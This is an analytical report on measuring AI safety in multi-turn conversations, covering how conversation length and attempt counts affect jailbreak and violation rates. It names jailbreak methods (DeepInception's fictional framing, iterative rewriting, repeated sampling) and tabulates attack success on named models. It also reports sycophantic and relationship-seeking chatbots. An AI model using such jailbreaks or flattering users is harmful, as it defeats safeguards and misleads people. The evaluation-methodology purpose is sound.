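| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Equivalent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 5.3 |
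| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | 5.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | 2.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | 0.2 |

Conley and Chang describe GPT-5.4's change as a ninefold increase and Gemini 3 Pro's as a shift of more than 54 percentage points. About ten independent attempts would produce GPT-5.4's change and about seven would produce Gemini 3 Pro's, even if neither model weakened during a conversation. Many multi-turn attacks are that long.

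It is unclear whether these attacks did, because Conley and Chang's description of the method gives neither a turn limit nor an average number of turns. They count an attack as a success if it reaches the attacker's goal, which resembles the any-violation rule. If the attacks lasted three turns on average, most of GPT-5.4's increase would need another explanation, such as the attacker's skill in adapting to refusals. If they lasted twenty, the risk per turn would have been lower than in the single-turn test.

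All three Amazon Nova models failed less often in the multi-turn test, by 26 to 35 points. Extra turns alone can't lower an any-violation rate, so the two tests must have differed in something besides the number of attempts, perhaps the harmful goals or the wording of the first message. The same differences could have raised or lowered the other models' rates, so the equivalent attempts are only a rough guide. A cleaner test would pursue the same goals both ways and give the single-turn attacker as many fresh attempts as the multi-turn attacker has turns.

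Comparisons within the multi-turn test are more reliable because all 15 models went through the same procedure. Grok 4.1 Fast did much better with reasoning switched on. Length alone would explain that gap only if attacks on the version without reasoning had almost four times as many turns.

Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. The result of this rule depends on the number of turns. If a multi-turn attack were equivalent to five independent attempts, every model with a single-turn rate between about 4% and 85% would need a review, even if it behaved identically in both tests.

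In its summary of the report, Cisco calls multi-turn vulnerability "a structural property of the current frontier" and concludes that companies need protection outside the model, such as guardrails that run alongside it. Cisco sells AI security products and says the findings are meant to inform one of them, Cisco AI Defense. This commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but the figures don't fully support the conclusion, because they don't show whether attacks succeed more often over several turns because models are weaker in conversation or because the attacker gets more chances.

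The multi-turn rate also affects a public ranking. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that Cisco's LLM Security Leaderboard gives equal weight to a model's resistance to single-turn and multi-turn attacks. With the rates above, GPT-5.4 would score 86.3, which is in the "excellent" band. If the multi-turn attacks lasted twice as long at the same risk per turn, it would score 77.0, which is in the "good" band.

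### The number of allowed responses

The same problem arises when an attacker makes several separate attempts at one request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) examines jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. A jailbreak usually counts as successful if any of the allowed attempts produces a harmful response.

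The researchers compared two attacks on the model Vicuna-7B, using 50 harmful requests. One, DeepInception, hides the request in a science-fiction story, and the other repeatedly rewrites the request.

| Protocol | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (1 response) | 64% (up to 25 responses) |
| Revised | 66% (5 responses) | 16% (up to 5 responses) |

Rewriting was ahead by 32 points under the original protocol and behind by 50 under the revised one. Nguyen and colleagues caution that rewriting not only had a different number of responses but also went from five separate searches to one, which left it fewer starting points. The DeepInception result is easier to interpret because the prompt stayed the same and only the number of responses changed. Its success rate doubled, but five independent attempts at 32% would have given 85%, so the successes were probably concentrated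 on the requests that were easiest for the attack.

Repeating a request can produce successes even without a jailbreak. When the researchers sent the 50 requests unchanged to Llama 2-7B, their strictest AI judge found no successes with one response per request. With 100 responses per request, it counted half of them as successes, and an informal manual check found about 42%. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving every method the same number of responses and, where possible, reporting success at several different numbers.

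### The same conversation for every model

Researchers can rule out length by having every model answer the same messages. Huang and colleagues, whose simulated-user test found that an early violation predicts later ones, did this with 229 real conversations of two to five turns. Sixteen models each answered all 541 user messages. The earlier replies in each conversation were always ChatGPT's originals, so no model could lengthen the conversation or change its direction.

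The judge tested each conversation against a list of requirements, such as not flattering the user. Each pairing of a conversation and a requirement is a check, and a model violates a check if any of its replies breaks the requirement. The researchers compared the results with their main benchmark, which scores only the reply to an opening message.

| Model | Opening turn: checks violated | Multi-turn: checks violated | Opening messages with a violation | Conversations with a violation |
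|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% | 32.2% | 38.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% | 40.7% | 47.2% |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% | 53.1% | 68.6% |
| Claude-Opus-4.7 | 30.7% | 55.4% | 61.5% | 85.2% |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% | 61.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% | 68.2% | 76.0% |

All 15 models tested on both opening messages and conversations had violations in a larger share of the conversations. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of replies each check covers. An opening message had about 3.2 checks of one reply each. A conversation had about as many checks, but each covered 2.4 replies on average, so the judge had nearly eight chances to find a violation instead of about three.

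The share of violated checks removes part of this effect. By that measure, two of the 15 models, GPT-4o and Gemini-3.0-Flash, did slightly better in the multi-turn test. The others did worse, but most by less than repeated chances would predict. If Grok-4.7 had broken a requirement independently on 13.8% of replies, it would have violated about 31% of the multi-turn checks instead of 20.1%. Only Claude-Opus-4.6 exceeded its prediction, violating 64.7% of the checks when the prediction was a little under 60%. These predictions are rough because the two tests used different messages. The researchers also chose conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply had no violation but a later one did, so the later messages may have been unusually likely to provoke violations.

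The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.73. Claude-Opus-4.7 and Claude-Opus-4.6 dropped the most, from fifth and sixth place to 11th and 14th. Length can't explain the drop, since every model answered the same number of messages. The two models broke the requirement to avoid slang and other imitations of casual human speech in 74% and 86% of the relevant checks, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. They also flattered users more often. An evaluator who tested only opening messages would have missed a real difference in behaviour.

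### Rankings at three turns and five turns

*TAF-MED*, the medical benchmark of 4,000 three-turn conversations, also gives every model the same user messages, but each model sees its own earlier replies. The first reply was unsafe in 26.4% of conversations. If all three replies were independent and had that same unsafe rate, 60.1% of conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply. The actual figure was 71.6%, so having three replies instead of one explains much of the increase but not all of it. The next table makes the same comparison for six of the eight models. Collapse is the share of conversations with a safe first reply in which a later reply was unsafe.

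| Model | Unsafe first reply | Any unsafe reply, expected at that rate | Any unsafe reply, actual | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 38.2% | 35.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 49.6% | 74.2% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 57.5% | 86.6% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 59.1% | 97.2% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 71.0% | 80.8% | 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 79.5% |

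Gemini 2.5 Pro's first replies were about as safe as DeepSeek's and safer than GPT-5.4 Mini's, but almost all of its conversations included an unsafe reply later. Its actual rate of unsafe conversations is far above the expected rate, which is good evidence that the follow-up messages were more likely than the opening request to elicit unsafe replies from it.

Llama 4 Maverick's actual rate almost equals the expected one, but its risk wasn't constant, which is visible only in the turn-by-turn rates. Its share of unsafe replies rose from 55.0% on the first turn to 83.4% on the second and third. The unsafe replies were also concentrated in the same conversations, which lowered the conversation rate by about as much as the rising risk increased it.

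Four of the 28 pairs of models changed order between first-turn failure and collapse. In each of the four, DeepSeek or Gemini had the safer first replies but collapsed more often than GPT-5.4 Mini or Llama. The reversal between DeepSeek and Llama is weak, because their collapse rates differ by only 2.4 points and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The two rates also cover different scenarios, because each includes only conversations with a safe first reply, of which Llama had 219 and DeepSeek had 371. If Llama's 219 were the easier scenarios, its collapse rate makes it look too good. Llama gave at least one unsafe reply in a larger share of conversations than DeepSeek, which matches their order on the first turn.

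The rate of unsafe second replies depended heavily on the wording of the follow-up. After a safe first reply, it was 79.9% when the user asked what other people in the same situation take and 21.5% when the user asked about getting the medicine from a pharmacy. A multi-turn test with different follow-ups could therefore produce a much larger or smaller increase at the same length.

In Joy and Farhan's five-turn medical dialogues, ranking the 20 models by per-turn rate gives nearly the same order as ranking them by conversation rate. The rank correlation, calculated from their results, is 0.97, and 12 of the 190 pairs of models change order. With equal lengths, the choice between these measures therefore made little difference to the overall ranking.

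Some pairs of models rank differently by turn than by conversation. GPT-OSS-120B gave unsafe answers on fewer turns than Llama-3.2-3B (34.9% against 42.8%) but in more conversations (78.3% against 72.3%). As in the earlier comparison with Llama-3.3-70B, the cause is how unsafe turns cluster within conversations, not conversation length.

For other pairs of models, the conversation rate saturates. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave unsafe answers on 66.1% of turns and Phi-4 on 56.1%, yet both had a conversation rate of about 95%. On a test this hard, the per-turn rate can still distinguish between the weaker models, but the conversation rate hardly can.

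Risk also clearly rose during the conversations in Joy and Farhan's study. Across all models, 5.9% of first answers were unsafe, compared with 75.7% of fifth answers. If all five answers had been independent and unsafe at the first-answer rate, 26% of conversations would have had at least one unsafe answer, far below the actual 86.8%. The script makes each message more forceful than the last, so the increase came from growing pressure and not from length by itself.

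### What a fair comparison reports

A fair comparison needs four figures or facts besides the conversation rate: how long the conversations were, what ended them, the per-turn rate and a score at a fixed length. For models A and B, assuming a turn limit ended every conversation, the report could look like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 8 | 30 |
| What ended the conversations | Limit of 8 turns | Limit of 30 turns |
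| Turns with a flag | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Conversations with a flag | 14.9% | 26.0% |
| Conversations with a flag in the first 8 turns | 14.9% | 7.7% |

If lengths vary, the report should give the number of conversations at each length, or at least the median and spread, along with the result of a length-only baseline.

The stopping rule should cover refusals, successful attacks and users who leave, as well as the turn limit. In attack tests, it should also include how many responses the attacker could get from the model, counting any from abandoned branches. Two tests with a ten-turn limit aren't comparable if one ends at the first refusal and the other lets the attacker try again.

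The per-turn rate should be the pooled rate, preferably reported with a separate rate for each turn position. The separate rates would show whether a model gets worse as a conversation goes on, which Conley and Chang's two totals can't show.

For the fixed-length score, the evaluator has to use a length that both models reach. Scoring the first 8 turns ranks models A and B correctly, but it doesn't measure how model A would behave on turn 20. The evaluator can only learn that by running longer conversations with model A.

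## When a score that rises with length is the right one

For some questions, a longer conversation should get a worse score. The case for judging a conversation by its worst turn rests on three premises:

- One reply can do all the harm.
- Later good replies don't undo it.
- A person who talks to the model for longer receives more such replies.

If all three conditions are true, removing the effect of length would hide part of the risk. They fit some harms much better than others, so an evaluator has to check them for the behaviour being scored.

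### Harm that one reply completes

*TAF-MED* counts a conversation as a failure even if the model returns to a safe answer, because "later recovery cannot retract guidance already disclosed". It applies the same reasoning within a reply, where a warning or a referral to a doctor doesn't cancel a dose given alongside it.

*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to everyday tasks. It tests 16 models on 195 conversations of three or four turns, with photos. In one, the user puts raw chicken on a cutting board and later wants to prepare a cold tomato dish on the same board without confirming that it is clean. A model that gives unsafe advice fails the case even if it corrects itself later. The judge assesses each reply using only the information available at that point. Without this restriction, longer conversations would also give the judge more hindsight for faulting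 early replies.

The argument for scoring a conversation by its worst turn, or by whether it contains any violation, is strongest when the user wants dangerous information. Someone who asks how to make a poison has what they need after one complete answer, and a later refusal doesn't undo that. Repeating the instructions adds little harm, so counting the conversation only once is also reasonable.

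The argument is weaker when the user would rather be safe. If the chatbot in the invented conversation about a cold withdraws its advice before the user has taken any painkillers, the withdrawal may prevent all the harm. *TAF-MED* doesn't measure whether users act on replies, but it cites a US survey in which 14% of recent users of AI for health information reported skipping a visit to a healthcare provider. This suggests that AI answers influence some decisions, but it doesn't show how quickly people act on them.

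Corrections can also at least partly undo false beliefs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that after a chatbot had argued for a conspiracy, a corrective debriefing lowered belief in it by 19.2 points, to below its level before the conversation. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis in which corrections reduced the influence of misinformation but didn't eliminate it. A debriefing designed to correct one belief probably also works better than a chatbot's next good answer would.

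Under the scoring rules in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), a warning doesn't cancel unsafe help, but a later correction does affect the score of the whole conversation. The drawback is that the judge must decide how much a correction should change the score.

### Harm that builds up

The worst-turn rule suits flattery and emotional dependence less well, because their effects may depend on repetition. However, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found small effects after one conversation. Compared with people who had used a neutral chatbot, those who had discussed a personal problem with a flattering one expected to need more effort to make someone close to them understand the problem.

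In a three-week study with 1,364 participants, the flattered group also reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale). Their sense that the chatbot understood them grew from session to session. The chatbot was designed to flatter throughout, so neither experiment shows what a single flattering reply does.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials. In one, 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and in the other, 1,506 adults talked to it once. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user or avoid one. After a month of regular use, people with the relationship-seeking versions scored 5.8 points higher out of 100 on intention to seek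 AI companionship. A month after a single session, the difference was 1.3 points, which could easily be chance.

This comparison supports a role for repetition but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't assign people to the two trials at random. Also, the regular users answered at the end of a month of conversations, while the others had gone a month without one.

If repeated flattery matters, a score should still rise with length, but flattering replies after the first don't change an any-violation score. The number of flagged turns per user over a week or a month would be a better measure.

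The maximum-score rule can also rank models in the wrong order. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, moderately relationship-seeking models produced the most attachment, and the most extreme version produced less. A judge that scored how strongly each reply sought a relationship would still give the extreme version the worst score.

Some risks don't appear in any single turn. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that seem ordinary until one reads them alongside earlier signs of distress, sometimes from a different conversation. The judge needs the earlier messages to recognise the risk. If it scores each turn without them, every score may be low, and then the maximum is low too.

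### What users receive and what models tend to do

A user's exposure is how much of the behaviour they encounter in actual use. A model's propensity is how readily it shows the behaviour on a given turn or over a fixed number of turns. Exposure should rise with the number of turns, while a measure of propensity should not rise just because a conversation is longer.

Suppose a model commits a violation on 0.5% of turns, independently, and two people use it for a week.

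| | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in the week | 10 | 200 |
| Per-turn rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Expected violations | 0.05 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one violation | 4.9% | 63.3% |

The per-turn rate alone doesn't show that the heavy user is about 13 times as likely to encounter a violation. A reader who saw only the last row might think the model behaves worse towards heavy users, although it treats both users alike. An evaluator can report both the per-turn rate and the figures in the last row.

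Exposure is often better measured per user and per week than per conversation. If the heavy user has four conversations of 50 turns in a week, about 22% of such conversations contain a violation. If the user instead has 40 conversations of five turns, about 2.5% do. The chance of at least one violation during the week is 63.3% in both cases.

### OpenAI's figures for users and messages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show possible signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment. A flag here marks such a sign in the user, whether or not the model responded well.

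| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

The ratio for suicide is hard to interpret because the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

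The share of users is larger because one flagged message is enough to count a user for the whole week, while all of that user's other messages lower the share of messages. This is the any-violation rule applied to a person's week. If users send M messages a week on average, and flagged users have k flagged messages on average, then

share of messages = share of users × k/M.

The average number of flagged messages per flagged user equals the average number of messages per user that week, divided by the ratio in the table. For psychosis or mania, the ratio is 7. If the average user sent 7 messages a week, each flagged user would have one flagged message on average, and if the average user sent 70, each would have ten. So we can't tell from the ratio alone how clustered the flagged messages are.

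*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. That gives about 3.7 flagged messages per flagged user. If the same number of flagged messages were scattered at random among users, about 0.26% of users would have one, instead of 0.07%. The flagged messages therefore seem to cluster in a small group of people.

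The figure of 3.7 is rough because rounding in OpenAI's percentages alone allows anything from about 1.7 to 5.9, and because the two sources describe different months. It is also an average, so most flagged users could have one such message while a few have dozens.

With 700 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 490,000 people. That number is more useful for planning support than the share of messages, even though it would rise if everyone sent more messages.

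### When most flags are false

Scattered false flags inflate the share of users more than the share of messages. Suppose one in ten of the messages flagged for psychosis or mania were flagged by random mistake. These mistakes would make up 0.001% of all messages but affect about 0.026% of users, more than a third of the 0.07% of users flagged. OpenAI warns in a footnote that because real cases are so rare, finding enough of them means tolerating some false positives.

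The argument for the worst-turn rule fails when most flags are false, because longer conversations then collect more false flags without exposing the user to more harm. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tested a method for finding the user turns that contribute to a safety failure. On 587 harmless but difficult conversations, it wrongly flagged 731 of 3,683 user turns, or 19.8%. The conversations averaged 6.3 user turns, so if errors were independent, about 75% of conversations that long would have at least one false flag. A separate detector that assessed each conversation as a whole wrongly flagged 20.4% of the conversations.

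Judging the whole conversation doesn't guarantee a low error rate. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 versions of AI judges on harmless conversations with AI companions and reported false-positive rates from 3% to 90%. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 26%, so it could report failures in about a quarter of conversations with a companion that had done nothing wrong.

The labels in *TAF-MED* are much better. Two physicians checked 400 conversations and found an unsafe reply in 282 of them, while the AI judge found one in 264. The reported agreement of 93.5% implies that the physicians confirmed about 260 of the judge's 264. The conversation rate in *TAF-MED* is therefore more likely to be slightly too low than too high.

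### Scoring only the last reply

A rival rule scores only the last reply. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) use it in *DistressBench* to score 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Of these, 419 have several user messages, nearly always three. Clinicians wrote the user messages and revised a list of criteria for each conversation, such as recognising the danger or naming a crisis line. The researchers argue that meeting a criterion only in an earlier reply doesn't help the user.

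The judge scores one reply per conversation, so extra turns don't add chances to pass or fail. Models still scored lower in conversations with several user messages than in those with one (68.5% against 74.2%). Rein and colleagues point out that the longer tasks may be harder or have more demanding criteria, so the gap doesn't show that models get worse as a conversation continues.

The main drawback of final-turn scoring is that it misses harm in earlier turns. In *TAF-MED*, it would have passed 742 of the 2,864 conversations that contained an unsafe reply. It can also miss help that the model gave earlier. Rein and colleagues examined 200 conversations in which a model had identified the crisis but left out a recommended step. In 21% of those with several turns, the model had offered a way to reach human help in an earlier reply but not in the last one.

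A user who receives a crisis line's number in turn 2 can still see it on the screen at turn 3. If dangerous guidance still counts after a later reply corrects it, useful guidance should still count after a later reply omits it. Scoring only the last reply is easier to justify for criteria such as calming the user, where the most recent reply may matter most.

The researchers also tested a rule that counts a criterion as met if any reply meets it. This changed 202 of 1,500 verdicts (13.5%) from 41 conversations. They describe the change as 13.5% more criteria met, but only 193 of the 202 verdicts changed from unmet to met. Agreement with clinicians fell from 0.810 to 0.612, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

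The clinicians had instructions to grade the last reply. As Rein and colleagues acknowledge, the result therefore shows that the judge applied the same rule as the clinicians, but it can't show whether final-turn scoring is better than other rules.

Here, an any-turn rule inflates scores for good behavior, because most of the criteria describe something a model should do and each extra reply is another chance to do it. The median model met 46.0% of the weighted criteria for de-escalation (helping to reduce the user's distress). If each of three replies independently had a 46.0% chance of meeting such a criterion, at least one would meet it 84% of the time.

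For criteria about avoiding harm, the alternative rule requires every reply to pass. The median pass rate on these criteria was 94.5%, and at that rate three independent replies would all pass only 84% of the time. Two extra turns would therefore lower this score by 10 points, while they would raise the other score by 38.

Even when only the final turn is scored, a longer reply still tends to score higher because it has more room to meet criteria. The top-ranked model's median reply had 747 words, compared with 320 for the models overall, and a simple adjustment for reply length moved the model from first place to seventh.

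Rein and colleagues also asked three clinicians to rate the safety of 492 individual replies, but discarded the ratings because kappa was only about 0.03. Kappa can be low when almost every reply gets the same rating, so that figure may understate how often the clinicians agreed. The physicians in *TAF-MED* reached a kappa of 0.858 on individual replies, probably because they only had to judge whether the reply gave guidance that would help the user carry out a specific plan. A worst-turn score needs a definition of a violation that experts can apply to individual replies this consistently.
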